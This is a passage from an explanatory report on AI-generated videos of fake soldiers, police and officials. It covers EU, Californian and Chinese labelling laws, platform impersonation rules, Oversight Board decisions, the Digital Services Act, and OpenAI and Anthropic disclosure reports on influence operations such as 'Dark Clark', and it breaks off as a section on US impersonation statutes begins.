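where *H* is the share of true claims a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims the person accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The average fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. For someone with no general leaning towards belief or disbelief, that is a fall from about 59% correct to 58%. The change is tiny, but it is in the wrong direction. Old or foreign footage with a false caption was common in Los Angeles in 2025 and again in the French riots of October 2026, and an AI label can't help with it.

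### The European Union

The EU, California, China and India have labelling laws, and India combines labelling with takedown duties. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that make generators and for the people who use them.

The makers of AI systems, or *providers*, must mark the systems' output in a form that software can read. Users, or *deployers*, who produce a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Only the deployer's duty directly concerns what viewers see.

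The deployer's duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, but COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that Article 50 kept its August date. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the exception was for providers of generators already on the market before 2 August, who had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, while newer systems had to comply from 2 August. The consolidated law reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* contains the same December deadline. That deadline has only just passed, so there has been little time to find out who complied.

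Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It adds that nobody has to label content published before the rules applied.

A code of practice also sets out practical steps for marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June and describes it as voluntary. The European Commission (2026) said in a press release that signatories could use the code to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, had approved it as adequate.

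The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic AI content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. An invented soldier resembles no existing person, but his army is an existing entity and the street behind him may be an existing place. The definition therefore probably covers "Bob" in Los Angeles. It less clearly covers a man in fatigues without insignia in front of a blank wall.

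Under the Act, if a deepfake is part of an *evidently* artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Viewers must get the information by the time they first see the content, so a notice on an account's information page, like the one for "Troops Against Trump", would probably not be enough. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers, so a hobbyist may not have to disclose anything.

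### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in September 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies.

The original duties apply to companies whose generators are available in California and have more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden data in images, video and audio to identify the company, the system and the time of creation, and they must offer the public a free tool for detecting their own output. They must also offer users a visible label, but users can decline it, so the law does not ensure that viewers see one.

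AB 853 tries to close that gap. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard and let users see it. They may not knowingly strip such data if keeping it is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test discarded the data. Also from 1 January 2027, websites may not knowingly offer generators for download that fail to add the hidden data. From 2028, camera and phone makers must give users of new devices the option of embedding provenance data in what they record.

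### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to nearly everyone who handles a clip. Generator companies must add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. For video, the visible label must appear on the opening frame and near the player. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Pawelczyk and colleagues note penalties both for removing labels and for labelling human-made content as AI-generated.

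Platforms must check what users upload and choose one of three notices. They label a clip as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, and as possibly AI-generated if it has no such metadata but the user declares the use of AI. If the platform has found only other traces of generation, it labels the clip as suspected AI. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence because viewers can distinguish a detector's guess from a signed record.

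The labelling requirement has a large gap, because a generator company may give a user a video without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The company must then keep records for at least six months.

### Two clips under three laws

Suppose an anonymous operator outside all three jurisdictions posts an unlabeled AI-generated clip of a soldier saying his unit is refusing orders. Suppose also that a professional satirist in Germany posts a clip of an invented general with a clear AI notice, and a stranger downloads it and reposts it without the notice.

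| Law | Anonymous soldier | Copied satire |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The generator's maker must mark the file. The operator must disclose if acting professionally and if people in the EU see the clip. | The satirist has complied. The copier probably has no duty. |
| California | The maker of a large generator must embed hidden data. The operator has no duty. | The hidden data is required here too. The copier has no duty. |
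| China | On a Chinese platform, the operator must declare the use of AI and the platform must check. | On a Chinese platform, the copier must declare it and the platform must check. |

In principle, the EU's rules apply to anonymous operators. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act binds providers wherever they are established, and foreign deployers if people use the output in the EU. But a regulator can't fine someone it can't identify, and the threat of a €15 million penalty would do little to deter a teenager in Burkina Faso who earned seven euros. Regulators can much more easily pursue the company behind the generator. The maker of an open-weight model still has to add the mark, because the Act's open-source exemption does not extend to Article 50, but the operator can remove the code that adds it.

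Article 50 does not require the person who copied the satire to label it, because it binds people who use an AI system, and downloading and reposting a video does not require one. The hidden mark may survive in the copy, but Article 50 does not oblige the platform to show it. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to reveal any provenance data that survives. That would help with a direct copy, but a screen recording normally loses the metadata.

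China's law is the only one of the three that clearly applies to people who copy content. Operators inside the country are also easier to catch under it, because Chinese platforms must verify their users' identities. The same checks would expose a real soldier who posted a complaint about his government.

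## Platform rules on impersonation and AI media

Labelling laws mostly apply to the people who make AI videos. Social media companies' rules also apply to people who repost those videos, and the moderators who enforce the rules decide whether most videos of fake soldiers stay online.

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* sets out who may hold an account on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. X's *Authenticity* (2025) covers both accounts and media, while YouTube's *Impersonation policy* deals mainly with channels. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, reproduces the platform's guidelines. TikTok revised the guidelines on 24 September 2026, but the changes mainly concerned the sale of regulated goods, and the clause on AI media remained in place the next day, according to ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated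 Content Labeling Requirement*.

| | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as a real person | Bans it if the aim is to deceive | Bans it unless the display name says "fan" or "parody"; also bans AI clips that give public figures political views they never expressed | Bans it if it may mislead viewers harmfully, including with a cloned voice | Bans it if deceptive; parody accounts need a label |
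| Posing as an institution | Bans it, including running a page in the institution's name | Bans AI clips that look like a real news source's work | Bans it, including copied branding | Bans it if deceptive |
| Inventing a person | Bans it if meant to mislead; Facebook also bars profiles for fictional characters | Bans it if the goal is to mislead | No rule in the impersonation policy | Bans "manufactured identities" used to disrupt or deceive |
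| Undisclosed AI media about public events | Requires disclosure; removes a clip only if it risks imminent physical harm | Requires a label; bans misleading clips on public matters even with one | Asks creators to disclose | Bans deceptive media that could cause wide confusion or serious harm; no general duty to label |
| Payment | May withhold it from content flagged as misinformation | Excludes government, politician and party accounts | Can remove creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use | Withholds it from misleading posts; suspends it for unlabelled AI war videos |

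YouTube announced its payment penalty alongside the disclosure requirement in 2023. TikTok bars government accounts, including those of defence ministries, from earning money on their videos, but an account featuring an invented soldier can earn money because it doesn't belong to a government.

### Accounts and clips

Impersonation rules work best when a real person can complain. One of YouTube's examples of banned content is an AI version of a person's voice, posted with false details to pass off a fake speech as real. The video of General Subramani matches that example almost exactly. When a video shows an invented sergeant, no real person can complain of being impersonated. The army he appears to belong to could complain as an institution, but a sergeant who grumbles about his orders doesn't claim to speak for the army, as a fake spokesman would.

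Meta, TikTok and X all ban deceptive invented people, but these bans mostly apply to accounts. "Jessica Foster" had an account that claimed to be hers. In contrast, @maybenotquitereal posted a clip of a Guardsman in Los Angeles and @JerryWillResist shared the clip of the Portland general, but neither account claimed to be the person shown. To act against clips like these, a moderator has to use the rules on AI media or spam.

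TikTok's AI rule is the strictest of the four. It covers any AI media that misleads people about matters of public importance, including crises such as conflicts. Social Media Today noted that a 2025 rewrite removed the words "fake authoritative sources or crisis events" from TikTok's summary of the rule. The detailed list still bans fake news reports and fake crises, but "authoritative sources" would have covered a fake soldier more clearly.

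X bans fabricated media in general terms, but its example about fabricated depictions of people mentions only real people. It also warns that it may take no action when it can't reliably tell whether media is misleading. Like the investigators, moderators looking at the Delhi soldiers without name tags would have been unable to tell reliably.

A rule about public matters is harder to apply to the videos of weeping soldiers who talk only about home. Spam rules may suit these videos better. TikTok excludes posts from its For You feed of recommended videos, where most people would see them, if they make misleading claims to boost views.

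### Why Meta left the coup video up

After Meta replied that the video of the colonel's coup broke none of its rules, President Macron called the company himself. He thought he had more leverage than anyone else, but the call didn't work, according to LBC.

Meta's misinformation rule helps explain its answer. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), Meta removes false content only when expert partners have determined that it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. A false report of a coup could conceivably bring people into the street, but the known reactions to the video were alarm rather than violence. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) classified the case as an AI incident on the ground that misinformation itself harms communities. Under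 Meta's rule, that sort of harm can justify a label but not removal.

Meta has three labels. It applies "AI Info" automatically when software finds standard AI markers in a still image, or when the user discloses the use of AI. "High Risk" is for altered or generated media that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. "High Risk AI" is for such media when there is also reliable evidence that AI was used. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can add the two High Risk labels.

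Three days after Macron learned of the video, it was still up, with a small notice that it "may have been digitally created or altered to seem real". Misbar (2025), citing France 24, adds that the video disappeared a few hours later. The notice was probably a High Risk label, since its wording follows the criteria for those labels.

According to Ground News' *Behind the video of the false coup in France*, the video's maker, whom the newspaper Libération reached, deleted it himself on 17 December, so its removal did not mean that Meta had given in to the president.

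Earlier that month, the same account had posted another fake coup report, this one attributed to the French broadcaster RFI. It drew more than three million views before it was removed. RFI could object to the use of its name, whereas the reporters in the later video were invented. It is unclear who removed the RFI clip or under which rule, so the two videos may have been treated differently for another reason. The French government would have had a better case against both videos on TikTok, which bans misleading AI media about a crisis even if it is labeled.

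### Bob, Jessica Foster and their successors

It is unclear what TikTok did about the "Bob" videos, or why Foster's account came down. Meta's rule against misleading profile information would fit her case. Meta also bans profiles for fictional characters, but only on Facebook, and Foster was on Instagram.

Removing an account does more damage to an operator than removing a clip. When Foster's account was removed, its operator lost more than a million followers at once, along with the link to the paid profile. An operator who loses one video of Bob can post another the same day, and other people's copies stay up unless the platform finds and removes them.

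Platforms can find some copies automatically. Meta says that once a fact-checker has rated a video, its software can detect and label near-exact duplicates. TikTok describes a similar system for catching altered versions of material it has already removed. But Meta now relies on fact-checkers only outside the United States. In January 2025 it announced that it was replacing its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. An American video like Bob's therefore no longer gets a fact-checker's rating that the software could apply to copies.

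Matching also does not catch replacements, because a new face reading a similar script counts as a new video. The Facebook page "America's Honor", which features AI-generated soldiers, started about four months after Foster's account came down, though it may have no connection with Foster's operator.

### The Oversight Board and the fake video of Haifa

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations don't. Its 2026 decision concerns war rather than riots, but it describes in unusual detail how an AI video gets past each of Meta's checks.

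On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The page presented itself as a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person posting was in the Philippines. The video got more than 700,000 views.

Six users reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. A classifier queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it because the queue was longer than they could handle. AFP had debunked a very similar video, but Meta's software did not apply that rating to this one. The Oversight Board suspects that the added text prevented a match.

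Meta's policy staff looked at the post only after the Board took up the case, and then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board disagreed and ruled that Meta should have added a High Risk AI label, though it accepted that the post did not meet the test for removal. It also criticised Meta for treating the lack of a warning from outside partners as a reason to find no violation. Several versions of the video were still circulating on Meta's platforms weeks later, all unlabelled.

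After the Board asked about the page's behaviour, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for offences that included misrepresenting their identity and abusing engagement. The page and the post came down as a result. Until then, the page had been eligible for Stars, a programme through which viewers pay creators. This is encouraging for cases of invented soldiers, because Meta could enforce its account rules without anyone having to prove that the video could cause violence. But Meta investigated only because the Board asked, and the Board can take very few cases.

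An earlier Board decision dealt with a video of a protest in Serbia. Somebody had added chants for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, so that it seemed to show his supporters marching in the Netherlands. The Board thought that this video, too, should have stayed up with a High Risk label.

The High Risk labels do not make Meta's systems show a post to fewer people. Users who try to share it may see a pop-up, which might discourage some of them. Some Board members thought this was too weak during a conflict and wanted Meta to also stop recommending such posts. The Board also asked for a separate set of rules on AI content, better detection, and many more High Risk labels. These changes matter most for video, because Meta can attach its automatic label only to still images. To label a video, Meta relies on the operator to disclose the use of AI or on a busy policy team.

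### X's pay rule

On 3 March 2026, during the war with Iran, X announced that it would stop paying creators who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without saying so. A first offence brings a 90-day suspension from the payment programme, and a second brings a permanent one. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls it the platform's first rule requiring disclosure of AI. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) points out that X did not ban the videos.

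X ended that payment programme in September, but X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, its successor, kept the penalty.

The penalty almost certainly does not cover domestic unrest. X does not define "armed conflict", but in ordinary use the term does not include the Los Angeles protests, the march on Parliament in Delhi or the French riots of October 2026. Riots and isolated acts of violence are also not armed conflicts under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. iHeart's *X Cracking Down On Users Who Post AI-Generated Videos Of Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that the rule does not cover AI misinformation outside conflict zones, including political deepfakes.

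Other terms of the new programme partly fill the gap. A post earns nothing if it contains misleading content or has a Community Note that users rated as helpful. Videos downloaded from another platform also earn nothing, so a person who copied a video of Bob from TikTok should get no money for it on X. Creators may not repeatedly ask people to like or follow them, and many of the weeping soldiers end their speeches with such a request. The programme is also closed to residents of many countries, including Burkina Faso and Pakistan.

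A suspension is a much larger penalty than losing the pay for one post. Suppose a creator earns $1,000 a month from 30 fake clips, or about $33 each, and X catches one clip in 100. Losing the pay for the caught clips would cost the creator an average of 33 cents per clip posted. A 90-day suspension would cost about $3,000, or an average of $30 per clip, so the creator would barely break even. X could therefore deter many profit-seekers, even with poor detection, if it extended the suspension to those who post fake clips of soldiers at protests.

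It would not deter everyone, because Foster's operator sought payment on another site, and a partisan or an intelligence service may not want X's money.

### The Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the largest platforms also have legal duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

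Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that their services create, including risks to public debate, elections and public security. They must consider how people might use fake accounts to manipulate the service. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against those risks. One listed measure is to mark realistic fake images, audio and video prominently and give users an easy way to flag them. This partly makes up for the AI Act, which does not address platforms, but the listed measures are optional, so a company can argue that others suit its service better.

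The DSA does not itself make false information, such as a lie about a coup, illegal. Platforms must deal promptly with reports of posts that break national or EU law. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA's rules, but it would have to show a failure in the company's systems, such as Facebook routinely leaving viral AI videos unlabelled for days. Showing this takes months or years, so a fine could not have helped Macron that week.

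Article 36 provides a faster procedure for emergencies. The Commission can require large platforms to take special measures for up to three months when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a large part of it. A hoax like the fake French coup would hardly qualify, and riots in one country might not either.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches concerned the blue tick that marks an account as "verified". Anyone could buy one without X properly checking who they were, and the Commission found that this deceived users. A purchased tick would help somebody pose as an official. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had dealt properly with the risks of Grok, particularly sexualised deepfakes. Neither case was about fake soldiers or police, but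 the Grok investigation could help establish how carefully a platform has to assess a generator it builds into its service.

### Satirists and real soldiers

Faster removal would have helped with the coup video, but it would also remove more jokes. The platforms all make some allowance for satire. X allows parody accounts that use a parody label, have a different profile picture from the target's, and include a word such as "parody" or "fake" both at the start of the account name and in the profile description. YouTube considers whether material is satire and whether it features public officials. TikTok allows spoofs but requires the AI notice on the post itself.

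A satirist can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a real soldier with a complaint has a harder time because his efforts to protect himself look like deception. Suppose a sergeant covers his name tape, opens an account under a false name, and films himself saying that his unit has orders to beat students. Facebook requires the name he uses in everyday life, so the false name alone breaks its rules. X does not require real names, but a moderator might take him for a "manufactured identity". TikTok could remove his video from the For You feed as an unverified claim about a crisis.

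He can appeal, and in the EU the DSA entitles him to a statement of reasons and a free complaint procedure. But the most convincing evidence he could offer is his name and unit, which he may not want to give to a company that has to answer his government's legal demands. The protest may also be over before the appeal is decided.

X allows law enforcement bodies to submit reports automatically if they get its consent first. An official embarrassed by a genuine video can report it as a fake, and moderators under pressure to act within an hour may have little evidence besides the official's word.

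The Oversight Board holds that preventing people from being misled is not, by itself, a legitimate reason to restrict expression. That principle protects the sergeant and the satirist, and is why the video of Haifa stayed online. Temporary limits are a reasonable compromise. A platform could stop recommending a disputed clip for a few hours, tell viewers that the soldier's identity is unconfirmed, and remove the clip only on good evidence of deception. The sergeant would lose part of his audience for an afternoon, but being wrongly labelled as AI-generated would harm him far more.

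## Disclosure reports on influence operations

Taking down a fake soldier's account does not reveal who ran it. AI companies, platforms, governments and research groups investigate who is behind organised campaigns and publish some of their findings in *disclosure reports*. These reports are the obvious place to look for evidence that states or political movements use fake soldiers and police officers, but the main ones from autumn 2026 describe many more fake journalists.

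### Publishers and their evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, can read what an operator typed and what the model answered. But they lose track of the text once the operator copies it elsewhere, so their investigators have to search public websites and social media for matching posts.

Platforms such as Meta know which accounts posted a video, when, and from what sort of connection, but usually not how somebody made it. Google runs both a chatbot and YouTube, and Microsoft both a chatbot and LinkedIn, so each can in principle see both how content was made and how it was posted. Viginum, a French government agency that looks for foreign digital interference, works mainly from public posts. So do most research groups, though they sometimes also obtain leaked documents.

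The publishers also share information with one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operator in the Central African Republic whom the company found after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that Meta acted against a Russian operation on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI.

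Investigators attribute an operation by looking for independent clues that agree. Anthropic linked three accounts to Iranian state propaganda bodies. The users had hidden their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in their conversations with Claude. Their documents had official footers, and public sources confirmed the identities of some of the people.

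Investigators can sometimes identify the contractor behind an operation but not its customers. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency because they all ran from one shared setup, but it could not establish which customers had paid for the articles.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate an operation's reach on a scale from 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, wanted a measure that uses only data outsiders can observe and verify as soon as a post appears. Ben Nimmo worked for the research company Graphika at the time and is now principal investigator at OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

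1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Established news media carry it.
5. A prominent person, such as a politician, repeats it or responds to it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The people running a Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" said that in May 2026 they emailed schools in Peru from a fake address in the name of Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

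An email to schools is private, so it does not register on the scale. Then the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that a school had held such an event, which takes the operation to Category Four. A Polish news report about the event prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) gives the politician's public response as the reason for the high rating of five. If Poland had imposed the ban, the rating would have been six.

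It could have been six anyway on a literal reading of the scale, because a school that holds an event has taken a concrete action, but OpenAI evidently didn't read it that way. The example shows that the scale mostly ranks how far a story spreads. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as an advantage, since analysts don't have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour.

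But the scale can miss operations that never try to go viral, a limit that *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses. OpenAI gave a low Category Two rating to the public posts of an operation that ran an X account called Focus Lens News, but said it lacked the evidence to assess the group's covert approaches to individuals. During unrest, a fake order from a general, sent to a private chat group of 50 officers, would barely register on the scale, yet it could do more harm than a clip with a million views.

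Fact checks and official denials count as signs of breakout, so a government that publicly refutes a fake may also help raise the fake's breakout rating.

The fake French coup of December 2025, a hoax by a teenager who earned seven euros, would probably score at least five by these criteria, since news media covered it and Emmanuel Macron complained about it in public. Of the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, only Dark Clark has scored a five.

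### "Dark Clark"

OpenAI described the operation on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators worked from Russia and targeted several Latin American countries, including Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some of their work concerned local politics.

The operation depended heavily on people. Its operators ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, with an invented leader, "Mia Clark". Using her name, they hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre produced more than 60 articles. Much of this output was original research by employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

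The operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work. They wrote reports to an unknown superior with it, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they did use ChatGPT for some fakes. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) mentions forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

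Two of the recordings imitated state employees. In one, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, which appeared during anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the Bolivian government issued a denial.

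The Bolivian clip is the closest of these fakes to the invented officials of Los Angeles and Delhi. During real unrest, a stranger claiming inside knowledge warns the public what the authorities are about to do. Because the fake was a voice, it had no name tape or shoulder patch to get wrong, and it avoided most of the usual mistakes. The denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but people rushing to store water would have been stronger evidence of an effect.

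The evidence for the effects in Peru is mixed. The operators told their superiors that some schools had sent back photographs of the events, and Extra's report confirms that one event took place. But OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for things they had nothing to do with. The evidence linking the fake email to the event therefore comes partly from people who exaggerated to impress their superiors.

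The same habit weakens one clue to the operators' identity. They claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, a successor to the influence network of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. One was a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but an employee, a rival or an admirer might do that. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both sets of activities.

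### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented journalists to place articles about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators had ChatGPT polish long articles in English and draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under these names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

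Editors at the British website Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. One persona also posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a community section that staff do not review in advance.

OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and a separate campaign of social media comments Category Two. The comments drew few likes or replies. The articles often attracted little reaction too, although one outlet that published them had a potential audience of nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial company acting for a client, but it could not identify either.

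The Iranian operators benefited more from AI than the Russians did. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years ago.

### Fake soldiers in the 2026 reports

Anthropic's September report describes nine cases of influence work between December 2025 and August 2026. None involved an AI-generated video of a soldier or police officer.

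| Case | What the operators faked | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operator, Central African Republic | Letters from the gendarmerie and defence ministry; local authorship of radio content | 4 |
| Iranian state bodies | Statements in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson; claims by Western research institutes | 3 |
| Supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League | News stories in Bengali | 3 |
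| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | A human rights group; supposedly independent UN testimony | 3 |
| French advertising agency | About 70 news websites and their journalists | 2 |
| Turkish company, Malaysian politics | About 1,000 X accounts; intelligence dossiers | 2 |
| Network linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | A real activist's Telegram account; AI-generated "ordinary Iranians" | 2 |
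| Marketer in Kenya | Tweets from supposed citizens | 1 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Independent sourcing for state claims | Not given |

Press accounts of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines also describe no AI-generated videos of soldiers or police, so none were reported in any of the eleven cases. The nearest matches are two fake recordings of civilian officials, both from Dark Clark, and the forged Central African papers and Iranian statements, which involve security forces but no video. Anthropic also found a criminal who sold stolen card data from a web address named after the French national police, but it believes the name was branding for the shop.

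Eleven cases are too few to show that fake soldiers are rare in influence operations. If a share *q* of all operations used them, the chance of finding none in a random sample of eleven would be

(1 − *q*)¹¹

That chance is 31% if one operation in ten uses them, and still about 9% if one in five does. The sample is also not random, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases.

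Another explanation for Anthropic's zero is that Claude does not generate images or video. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 1,500 image descriptions, which Anthropic thinks he probably fed to other companies' models. If someone made a fake soldier, Anthropic might see only a short script about missing home.

Influence operations use invented people who talk to the camera. The MEK-linked network animated its "ordinary Iranians", gave them Persian voices and concealed that they were AI-generated. According to CFR, the Russian operation that Meta disrupted promoted a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute and used AI-generated personas and face-to-camera videos. Its operators could presumably have put those personas in uniform. But a foreign operator who wants to shape opinion over several years may have more use for an invented journalist or expert,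 whom editors can publish repeatedly. An invented sergeant is more useful for an operation that lasts about a week, and editors would ask which unit he belongs to.

Most known cases of fake soldiers were found outside these investigations. Reporters usually start from a finished video, as NBC News did with the fake Ukrainian soldiers, whereas AI companies start from an account and may never see the video. The count of zero in the companies' reports therefore probably reflects where the companies look as well as what operators do.

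### What the reports miss

An AI company can study only the users of its own models. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian-origin operation aimed at Africa and Britain that tried to make its videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI could still see part of it because the same people used ChatGPT. If an operator does everything with open-weight models on a home computer, no AI company has records of it, and no one is likely to discover the operation until the videos reach a platform.

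Disclosure reports miss lone profit-seekers for a different reason, which is that they do not fit the usual definition of an influence operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also follows that definition. The maker of the French coup video mostly wanted traffic, by his own account, and Mike Wayne posted his clips of New York police openly under that name. OpenAI has tools for tracing videos back to Sora, so it may have known a good deal about the people behind fake soldiers and police officers without having a reason to report on them.

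This limit is partly deliberate. OpenAI says its investigators look for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination, and do not try to suppress political debate. The limit also has merits, because an AI company that published files on everyone who made a rude video about a general would be more dangerous than most of the videos.

Domestic campaigns get uneven coverage. Anthropic reported on Kenyan and Bangladeshi operators who targeted their own countries, but it attributed none of its nine cases to an American party or agency. Viginum's task is foreign interference, so a French movement that fabricated French police officers would normally fall outside it. Most of the fake soldiers and police in the American cases appeared in content about American politics, and nothing suggests that foreigners made them. Because disclosure reports mostly cover foreign states, readers who rely on them will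 tend to see those states as the main source of the problem.

The publishers also have their own interests. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that had joined the American debate over data centres. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI is not neutral because it wants to build data centres. OpenAI was restrained in this case, however. It did not claim that foreigners were driving opposition to data centres, and it gave the two campaigns low ratings of one and two.

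Outsiders can check some of the companies' work. Anthropic lists web domains, account names and other traces from its cases, but nobody else can read the prompts. Governments often publish less, as Delhi Police did when they traced accounts to Pakistan.

Disclosure reports will also rarely reach a crowd while it is still in the street. The fake recording from the Bolivian protests spread in May 2026, and OpenAI's report appeared in October. A careful report can still help historians and other investigators. Companies can share account details with platforms sooner, as OpenAI did with Meta, and this is probably more useful during a riot than the published report.

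### Production and persuasion

People can easily mistake fluent text, credible websites and lifelike faces for evidence of influence. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but notes that whether they influence public opinion is still an open question.

The autumn reports support this caution. The French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them with hundreds of fake accounts, but reached only Category Two. Dark Clark reached Category Five with a fake email address and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. According to LAist, Nimmo told an interviewer in 2024 that AI helps operators produce content but does not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a credible way, and the 2026 reports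 are fairly consistent with this.

Even a large audience would not show that an operation had influence. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise. None of the eleven cases includes this comparison, and the experiments on deepfakes mostly measure belief rather than behaviour.

Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official who wrote the CFR article, puts more weight on production. She concedes that the Burke Institute campaign had a modest reach, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Three. But she was struck by how much the operators had built: an institute with research papers, an index of countries' sovereignty and a list of experts, some of whom had never heard of it. AI helped promote all this in several languages without the errors that used to give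 such campaigns away, and operators can keep such an operation ready for use in a crisis.

Low reach may also result from early discovery. Anthropic notes that it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so their poor scores don't show how they would have done if left alone. Nimmo has warned that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

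Brandt's argument is a good reason to investigate operations early, but it is not evidence that they persuade anyone. DiResta's caution seems right about opinion on the present evidence, but it does not apply to every kind of action, because people can obey an official without being persuaded. If the operators' account of Peru is true, schools held events about Bandera because a message seemed to come from the education authority. A plain email in an official's name would then have changed behaviour more clearly than any of the synthetic faces in these reports.

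## United States law on impersonating soldiers, police and officials

Most US laws against impersonating soldiers, police and officials are older than AI video and punish people who pose as officials themselves. They therefore apply more readily to a caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as an official than to someone who posts a video of an invented National Guard soldier.

### Six statutes

The table begins with four federal crimes from Title 18 of the U.S. Code (U.S.C.), the official collection of federal statutes. It ends with two state laws, one from New York, where the fake police arrests of December 2025 were set, and one from California, where the "Bob" videos were set.

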